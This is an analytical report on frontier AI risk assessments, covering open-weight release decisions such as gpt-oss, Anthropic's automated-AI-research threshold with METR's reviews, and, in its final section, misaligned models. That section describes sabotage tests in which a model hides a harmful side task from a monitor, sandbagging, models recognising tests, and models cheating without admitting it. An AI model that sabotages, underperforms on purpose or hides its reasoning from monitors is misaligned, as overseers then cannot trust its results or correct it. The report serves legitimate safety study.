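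Neither change helped much with hacking, because the original model never refused those tasks and seldom found anything useful online. The retrained version did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the difference could be due to chance. It could not complete any of the simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code offline, but doing so against a live system would probably set off alarms.

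### The two comparisons behind the release

OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, one of its closed models, which it had judged to be below its High threshold. The retrained model did worse on almost every test. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity.

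This is a relative capability assessment, in which a model is judged acceptable because it is weaker than one already judged acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such comparisons become less reliable near a threshold, where a small gain on a benchmark could mean a meaningful increase in risk. OpenAI's o3 was near the threshold in biology. METR (2025), which reviewed the company's method, points out that o3 had beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in protocols, so much of the case that gpt-oss was acceptable depended on that one skill.

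The deployment record of o3 is also weak evidence about the risk of gpt-oss, because OpenAI ran o3 on its own servers, where it could watch for misuse and ban users. A lack of serious harm under those conditions would not show that an equally capable model is safe to release with open weights.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of them scored close to the retrained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to publicly available biological capabilities but would not significantly advance them. Both comparisons contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI had not retrained the rival models, so it probably underestimated their capabilities and overstated what gpt-oss would add.

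The baseline changed during the study. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological risks, found that the retrained gpt-oss was generally better. It scored about three to five points higher on average than R1 with web browsing. Then Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison, and most of the advantage disappeared. OpenAI might well have released gpt-oss anyway, since three to five points is a small lead, but a rival's release can lower a model's marginal risk even when the model's own capabilities haven't changed.

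Comparing models one at a time can also miss part of the risk, because an attacker can use several models, each for what it does best. A model that leads on only one task can therefore still add to the risk. No open model was best at everything, and gpt-oss was significantly better than the other three on a test of practical laboratory troubleshooting.

### What the outside reviewers could check

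METR reviewed the study under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI asked for test improvements it could make within 14 business days, and did not ask whether it should release the model. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. Among other changes, OpenAI added training data on protocol errors and reran ProtocolQA after fixing faults that had inflated the scores.

METR also asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal them or explain how it chose them. This is a serious gap because the argument for gpt-oss relies on o3 being below High. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss was weaker than o3, but they cannot check whether o3 was far enough below the threshold to serve as a reference.

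OpenAI may also have assumed too weak an attacker. METR notes that OpenAI's assumptions left out the possibility that a biology start-up would retrain the model extensively for legitimate reasons and then publish the result. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small datasets and simple tools. OpenAI plans to reassess its evaluations as elicitation techniques improve. If a reassessment of gpt-oss is worrying, OpenAI can only warn people, whereas it could add safeguards to a closed model.

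### Choosing a baseline

Marginal risk depends on what the developer compares the model with, and each baseline answers a different question.

| Baseline | What the comparison shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | How much AI as a whole adds to the danger | SaferAI's cyberattack scenarios |
| The internet | How much this model helps someone who has no other AI | Anthropic's planning trial for Opus 4 |
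| The developer's last model | Whether the new release changes the developer's own contribution | Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet 4 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| A rival's model | Whether withholding the model would deprive attackers of anything | OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with Kimi K2 |

The last two baselines rise as models improve. A developer can avoid this by using a fixed date as the baseline, as OpenAI does when it asks whether a harm is new compared with the tools of 2021. Anthropic similarly defines its threshold for novel biological weapons relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

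Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of attack causes 100 expected deaths a year without AI. Different companies then release a series of open-weight models, each of which raises the figure by 20%.

| Models released | Expected deaths per year | Increase over the previous model | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 120 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 144 | 20% | 44% |
| 3 | 173 | 20% | 73% |
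| 4 | 207 | 20% | 107% |
| 5 | 249 | 20% | 149% |

If every company allows itself to add up to 25% to the existing risk, all five models pass. After ten such releases, the expected deaths would be more than six times the original figure. A rule that the total must not double would stop the fourth model.

Imprecise tests make this problem worse. Some tests of gpt-oss had margins of error several percentage points wide, so they could not reliably detect a small difference between two models. A series of developers could each honestly report no significant difference from the best available model while real ability kept rising. Wallace and colleagues write that developers of open-weight models should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could reach High or Critical without any clear jump.

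### Would withholding the model help?

The case for using marginal risk is that a release decision should depend on its consequences. If attackers can already download an equally useful model, withholding another one will not stop them, but it will deprive other people of a model they could run privately, adapt to their work or study for safety research.

This argument holds only if the existing model is a real substitute for the new one, which similar test scores do not guarantee. A new model may be easier to retrain, make fewer things up, or be much cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, compared the costs of two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget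 could make about 45 times as many attempts with the cheaper model, so that model could add considerable risk without being more capable.

The argument also leaves nobody responsible for the total risk. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully say that withholding its own would not have reduced the danger, even though the danger would not exist if both had withheld theirs. Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, each release permanently raises the baseline against which the next one is compared.

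A fixed baseline would reveal the rising total risk, but it could also require a company to withhold a model even if that protects no one. It therefore makes sense to use marginal risk to predict what a company's own decision will change, and absolute risk to judge whether the situation is acceptable and whether governments or the whole industry need to act.

OpenAI checked gpt-oss against both its High threshold and rival models. That was better than comparing it with rivals alone, but the protection depends on how good the criteria for High are, and OpenAI has not published them.

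### Company rules on marginal risk

OpenAI also has a rule for more dangerous models, which it did not need for gpt-oss. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This last condition is the rule's weak point, because if the other developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI's could be stronger and still be poor. Fortune reported that the rule had drawn criticism.

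Anthropic once promised to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of AI development. The July 2026 version of its policy still requires it to assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and to say so if that risk is significant, even if its own marginal contribution is small.

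Anthropic has further duties if it finds that the risk from such AI systems across the industry is high but justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it would add little to that risk. It must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

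These rules make it harder for a moving baseline to hide the total risk, but they do not limit that risk. Anthropic could report a high absolute risk, obtain both approvals and proceed. The policy contains some conditional promises to wait. For example, if Anthropic has a clear lead in developing models that can automate AI research, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it must match their standard of safety. Both promises depend on knowing what competitors are doing, which Anthropic admits it often will not know.

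### Newer open-weight models

The open-weight models available in 2026 are much more capable. As late as November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K2 Thinking was "only a modest improvement" on an earlier DeepSeek model. By July 2026, CAISI had judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, released in June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

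AISI similarly found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Estimates of the gap depend on the models and tests used. CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in overall ability, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index to put GLM-5.3, a later model, six to seven months behind.

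Kimi K3 followed in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, had become the first model to do this only three months earlier. Kimi K3 was still well behind the strongest models. It did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and TechInformed reported that its developer, Moonshot, had since released the weights.

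Neither government body tested these models as thoroughly as OpenAI had tested gpt-oss. CAISI did not remove GLM-5.2's built-in safeguards. AISI made no special effort to improve performance and thought this had probably lowered the scores slightly. The gpt-oss study gives some support to that view, because retraining hardly improved the model's hacking. Retraining improved the biology results much more, but the 2026 assessments did not measure how much the new models could help with a biological weapon.

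Comparisons of this kind are less reassuring than they were in 2025. A six-month lag behind the best models is reassuring only if the best models of six months ago were safe to release openly. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it considered even its strongest models well below High in cybersecurity, so a weaker open model seemed acceptable in that area. The same reasoning fails once a developer considers a leading model too dangerous for general release, as happened with Mythos Preview. At a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of that model would have arrived between August and November 2026, although AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump in capability.

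The comparison with rival models has also become easier to pass. A developer could now release a model with Opus 4.6's hacking ability and argue, correctly, that it adds little to the risk GLM-5.2 already poses. In August 2025, the same argument could have justified releasing only a much weaker model.

Wallace and colleagues thought even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They called for ways to stop people from retraining models for dangerous tasks and for investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats. AISI regards the lag as a few months in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download similar models.

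## AI research done by AI: judging a risk when the tests are too easy

If AI took over much of the work of AI research, models could begin to improve twice as fast, and defenders would have twice as much to prepare for in the few months before open-weight models catch up. Anthropic counts this automation of research as a catastrophic risk in its own right. During 2026 it had to judge the risk with few useful tests, because its models had saturated most of the existing ones.

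### Why faster research counts as a risk

Anthropic sets a threshold for automated AI research because rapid progress could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model able to help design a new virus is four years away, and that governments need three years to build better vaccine factories and early-warning systems. If progress doubles in speed, the model arrives in two years, a year before the defences are ready.

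Risk assessment would also fall behind. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. If AI progress doubled in speed, each report would have to cover what used to be six months to a year of progress.

Anthropic warned in its February Risk Report that, besides affecting the balance of power, models doing the research could cause a catastrophe if they had dangerous goals of their own. These concerns extend to fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but Anthropic's tests cover only AI research, which probably suits current models best and is easier to assess.

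### The July 2026 threshold

Anthropic's older threshold for this risk concerned the work of an entry-level researcher. The version in force since July 2026 is much more demanding, and a model can reach it in two ways.

One is replacement, which would require the models to be capable of substituting for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

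The other is acceleration, which requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, with automated research plausibly a substantial cause. The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect or the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much, whichever is higher. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

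Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a hypothetical normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit three times as useful. Together these have the same effect as nine times the computing power. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, with the same effect as 9 × 9, or 81, times the computing power.

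If computing power still triples, algorithms have to provide the other factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. Doubling overall progress through research alone therefore requires algorithms to improve about three times as fast.

The researchers themselves would have to speed up even more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic formula in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Under this formula, algorithmic progress speeds up by the square root of the increase in researchers' output. Applied to Anthropic's example, it gives these results:

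| Researchers' output multiplied by | Algorithmic progress speeds up by | Overall progress speeds up by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

A company whose researchers get twice as much done is therefore still far from the threshold. Anthropic also warns in a footnote that doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress. The table also doesn't account for new ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra allows for this and estimates that doubling Anthropic's overall pace would now take roughly a tenfold increase in researchers' output, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

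### February: a score just over the line

The February report mainly covered Claude Opus 4.6. The model scored 0.613 on one internal set of AI research tasks. Anthropic would have ruled out the dangerous ability if the score had been below 0.6.

Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's other tests of autonomous work too, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

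Anthropic reasoned that a model that cannot replace a beginner is far from automating a whole field. It also treats AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so it concluded that the risk from automated research of any kind was very low.

METR (2026) found several problems with the survey. Five of the 16 respondents at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had a different or easier standard in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered directly, and METR objected that Anthropic counted this person as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But when a company questions only people who gave worrying answers, any changed answers will probably make the model look safer.

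The answer options were also too coarse. The lowest was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have reported the same result, although few people would call a 40% chance very low. Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it would help decide whether the model needed the next safety level, and one heading was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more participants and an option for chances below 1%.

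Even a perfect survey on this question would have missed part of the risk. METR pointed out that AI could run and analyse all the experiments while people chose the direction of the research. This would not be full automation, but it could still speed up progress enormously. The acceleration test in the July policy covers this case.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated an important field. The months of use were good evidence by May, but Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model. Companies also can't get it for models they use only internally, where automated AI research would probably happen first.

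### Estimating how much more researchers get done

Another approach is to measure how much AI helps the people who do the research. A controlled trial should be the best way, but AI has become so useful that these trials are hard to run. Using data from early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced software developers 20% slower. It began a larger trial in August 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded that the new results were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI.

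METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and probably underestimated the benefit. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task.

Asking people how much faster they work tends to have the opposite bias. METR (2026) explained in May that people use AI to quickly do extra tasks that were not worth doing before. Someone who produces ten charts in the time one used to take makes charts ten times as fast, but nine of them may be of little use. METR therefore prefers to ask how much more valuable people's work has become, though this is harder to judge.

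Companies can also count what their staff produce. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) estimated what this implies for research output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and code and other work matter equally, output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. In the version METR published (2026), every model Kwa tried gave more than a twofold increase.

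The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. If AI needs twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and the result falls to 2. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and conclusion. One commenter on the post found that AI made it cheaper to try product ideas, but that good ideas turned up about as often as before.

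Even if 2.8 is right, the table above suggests overall progress would speed up by only about a third. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's view at the time that AI had not yet doubled the pace.

Anthropic's staff have since given much higher figures. Cotra cites informal reports that internal models now multiply staff output by about 12, which is close to Cotra's estimate of what a doubling would require. But self-reports tend to be too high and Cotra's estimate is very uncertain, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

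### August: what replaced the saturated tests

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion about automated research because its task-based tests had saturated, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products. The report also covered a more capable model, known only as "Model 2", which Anthropic had no plans to release, according to Axios. Without a release, there would be no months of outside use to support a low rating.

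Anthropic's new evidence included a harder test called CoBench, which Zvi Mowshowitz described on thezvi. It asks a model to find the underlying causes of real problems that Anthropic's researchers had solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. It estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%.

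CoBench is closer to real research than most benchmarks, and models are less likely to have seen the answers because the problems come from inside the company. But the scores look low because the easier problems were left out. If the easier problems had made up 40% of the original collection (an invented figure) and Model 2 could solve them all, it would have solved about 78% of the whole collection rather than 62.8%. We therefore can't conclude much from the distance to 85% unless we know how Anthropic chose that threshold.

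CoBench also tests only part of a researcher's job. It tests whether a model can find out why an experiment failed, but not whether it can decide which experiments are worth running. A model could exceed 85% and still choose poor projects, or score lower and still speed up research a great deal by doing the routine work. For the acceleration half of the threshold, Anthropic needed evidence about the pace of progress.

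Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale and so can keep rising when individual tests saturate. Anthropic's Opus models were on the existing trend, while its Mythos models were several months ahead of it. The company believed AI assistance had not caused that jump. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress, although it did much better on CoBench. Mowshowitz suspected Anthropic had built Model 2 for internal research and had not tried to improve its general skills. If so, a general index could miss the kind of improvement that matters most for this risk.

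Anthropic also interviewed specialists to find out whether AI was speeding up other sciences. One estimated that robotics research had become 10% faster, and physical bottlenecks seemed to limit the effect in biotechnology. Single interviews are weak evidence, but they fit the assumption that AI research would speed up first.

Anthropic also explained why reaching the threshold would not mean a catastrophe was near. The company is most worried about a feedback loop in which AI improves AI so quickly that one year of progress has the same effect as multiplying computing power by between a thousand and ten billion. It regards a doubled pace of progress as a possible early warning of such a loop.

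The gap between the warning and the danger may be small, however. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, as in Anthropic's example, a thousandfold gain in one year equals only a little more than three normal years of progress. The most extreme figure equals between ten and eleven. A company that has doubled its pace is therefore fairly close to the bottom of the range but far from the top.

### METR's assessment from inside the company

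METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the most thorough check. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They had far more access than METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the report alone.

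However, METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR depends on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. It thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent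 further acceleration over the next year.

The main public evidence is the AECI. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that recent internal models raised Anthropic's earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An outsider who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress, and would therefore find the acceleration much harder to notice.

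### What could bias the trend

A trend in an index is the strongest of the substitutes because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own productivity. It also measures progress directly, as the threshold requires. But the estimate depends on which models are included. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, which is well below the threshold. METR left two explanations open. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration wasn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

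The choice of curve also matters. To test whether overall AI capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI compared seven ways of fitting the data, including a straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning models, and an exponential curve. With only about a year of data after the bend, it is hard to tell whether a few strong models in a row are the start of a permanently faster trend or a single jump followed by the old pace.

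The benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, which AI developers can train models on more easily because a computer can check the results. Scores may therefore rise faster than the ability to do vaguer work, such as choosing a research direction. Saturation can have the opposite effect, because a model that already has nearly full marks on many tests can't score much higher, even if it is much better. METR's tests of publicly available models have this problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

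Finally, a trend shows that progress is faster but not what caused it. The policy requires only that automation is plausibly a substantial cause, so METR's guess of 80% does not need to be exact. The public can't check the basis for the guess because Anthropic removed it.

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

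This is a reasonable concern if faster AI research is itself the danger, because data on what makes Anthropic's research faster could help its competitors do the same. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping its methods secret, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Readers cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous to publish and how much was only commercially valuable.

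The redactions also prevent the public from checking some of the evidence behind METR's judgement of "about twice". The published index gives a figure slightly below two, with alternatives as low as 1.1, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

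### Whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The public and private versions of the August report had given different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped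 up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public statement was not false, but it presented an uncertain estimate as a clear negative. The estimate was 1.97 with a wide margin of error, so the true value was almost as likely to be above 2 as below it. When Anthropic could not rule out a biological risk from Opus 4, it acted as if the model might have crossed the threshold. In August 2026 it was similarly uncertain about automated research, but told the public that it had not reached a doubling.

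Anthropic's position then changed quickly. At the start of November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of its current models.

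The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Acting on an expectation is sensible for an early warning, since a company that waited for a full year of data could respond long after the acceleration began. But outsiders cannot check a forecast about unreleased models. By relying on one, Anthropic also avoided saying whether METR and Cotra were right that it might have crossed the threshold months earlier.

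Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop developing models. The company plans instead to complete ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models' goals systematically, improve its attempts to break its own safeguards, and publish risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. Mowshowitz judged in August that Anthropic was not close to finishing this work and that the work would not be enough even if finished. Anthropic's conditional promise to delay is also more relevant after this finding, because it concerns a company with a clear lead in automating AI research.

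Automation also makes later risk assessments less trustworthy. Anthropic's policy warns that, at this level, AI systems might do much of the research behind the assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommends that developers then apply very high standards of evidence and analyse whether their own models could have tampered with it.

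## Misaligned models: limited ability as the reason for a low risk rating

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Such a model could work against a company that lets AI do much of its research, and Anthropic treats sabotage of important work by misaligned models as a priority threat. Developers cannot reliably determine a model's aims, so Anthropic has relied heavily on what its models can do when rating this risk. A model that could not carry out serious sabotage unnoticed poses little risk of it, whatever its aims.

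Anthropic reasoned similarly when it ruled out a biological risk from Claude Sonnet 4. But a model tested for its ability to sabotage is also the potential saboteur, so it may have a reason to do badly.

### Why inability would be reassuring

Most ways of committing serious sabotage take many steps. To distort a company's safety research, for example, a model might have to alter many results over several weeks without arousing suspicion. Suppose, for illustration, that this takes 20 actions and that each has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. All 20 would go unnoticed only about 12% of the time. The developer would probably catch a failed attempt before one succeeded, and could then investigate the model and stop using it.

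This protection can disappear quickly as the model improves. By the same arithmetic, if its success rate rises to 99% per action, its chance of completing the plan rises to 82%. Limited ability also gives little protection against harm that takes a single action, such as leaking a secret.

### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic (2025) worked out the argument in a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4. It rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not completely negligible, and based this on three claims:

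- Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

Some of the evidence that Opus 4 was unreliable came from everyday use. It still made mistakes in two-digit arithmetic, and it had tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up.

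Anthropic tested concealment more directly. In one test, Opus 4 had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When it reasoned at length, it could not avoid mentioning the side task, which made it much easier to catch than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a second test, it had to do machine-learning research badly on purpose, and it generally either gave itself away or did the work adequately. In a third, it had to plan misbehaviour around occasional checks, and it did extremely poorly in the conditions most like real use.

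Anthropic was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability in any of these tests, and thought better prompts might noticeably improve the results. This is a significant weakness because the argument depends on an upper limit on what the model can do.

Anthropic also acknowledged that its evidence was less reassuring about one-off actions. It was least able to rule out that Opus 4 would try to harm the company by leaking its secrets, though it considered this the danger furthest removed from a catastrophe.

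### Whether a model might fail on purpose

A model that does badly on a sabotage test may lack the ability or may be deliberately underperforming, which is known as sandbagging. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI had found by December 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously.

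Anthropic's best reason for thinking that Opus 4's weaknesses were real was that earlier models had been unreliable in similar ways and had improved gradually. If Opus 4 was faking its weaknesses, models must have gone quickly from real incompetence to competence, and also acquired the skill and the inclination to hide it. This argument is persuasive as long as each model is only a little better than the last and developers train it in a similar way.

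Anthropic also pointed out that it had trained Opus 4 hard to perform well, which would make it difficult for the model to underperform on purpose. That is good evidence about coding, where training rewards success, but weaker evidence about secret sabotage, which developers do not normally train models to do well. Anthropic gave the model a little extra training on one concealment test, and it still did badly, which modestly supports the view that it lacked the ability and was not hiding it.

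Another of its reasons was that sandbagging would not help a saboteur, because people give an unreliable model less work and less access. This makes sense for general competence, but sandbagging on tests of concealment could help a saboteur, since a model that seems bad at hiding things will probably earn more trust.

Anthropic could also read the model's written reasoning during the concealment tests. To fake its results, Opus 4 would have had to recognise the test and decide to deceive the testers without writing any of this down, and then avoid revealing the deception anywhere else. That seems unlikely for a model that struggled with arithmetic. But Anthropic disclosed that its training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, so the lack of visible deception there was weaker evidence than it might appear. Anthropic moved away from this kind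 of training for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

A model that recognises a test can also behave better than it normally would, which makes evidence about its propensities less reliable. Anthropic saw warning signs of this in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 while outsiders were still reviewing the pilot. It expected that models might fairly soon be able to deliberately subvert many of its assessments, and that it might have to redesign many of its methods.

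Test scores can be too high as well as too low. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted to cheat, which can make a model look more capable than it is. Overestimating a model's ability is the safer error for the inability argument. It is more worrying that the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning, so developers can't assume that misbehaviour will be visible there.

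### Stronger models, weaker evidence of inability

In February 2026, Anthropic again rated the risk of sabotage by its model as "very low but not negligible", in this case for Claude Opus 4.6. The model was highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, so Anthropic could no longer argue that its best model broke down after tens of minutes. Anthropic also used the model widely in research, model training and security, sometimes with no human operator.

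The argument therefore depended more on whether Opus 4.6 could hide dangerous goals. Anthropic claimed that its experience with earlier models gave it little reason to expect such goals, and that its alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits of the model's behaviour, had found none. It also claimed that Opus 4.6 could not undermine that assessment and had limited ability to work through hard problems without writing down its reasoning.

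Anthropic explained its rating with two extreme cases. Serious sabotage would be very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything they did. It would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Opus 4.6 fell between the two, and each new model that takes on more work with less supervision moves closer to the second.

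METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's separate, more detailed report on Opus 4.6. METR found that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic split the question of ability into parts, including whether the model could reason without showing it, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively.

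By June, capability tests alone could no longer set an upper limit on a model's abilities. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model evaluated by METR had completed. METR said it would need more hard tasks to establish a limit. It still believed that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on, and because its abilities seemed roughly in line with the existing trend. These are reasonable grounds for a judgement, but clear failure on a set of necessary tasks would be stronger evidence.

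### The premises of the August 2026 report

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, Axios reported, though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating. The analysis focused on Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

Anthropic distinguished misalignment it already knew about from two unknown kinds. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, its reasoning amounts to

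*risk = chance that it exists × harm it would do without safeguards × chance that safeguards fail*

Anthropic defended low values for these quantities with eight claims. The right-hand column shows what each one mainly depends on.

| Claim | Main basis |
|---|---|
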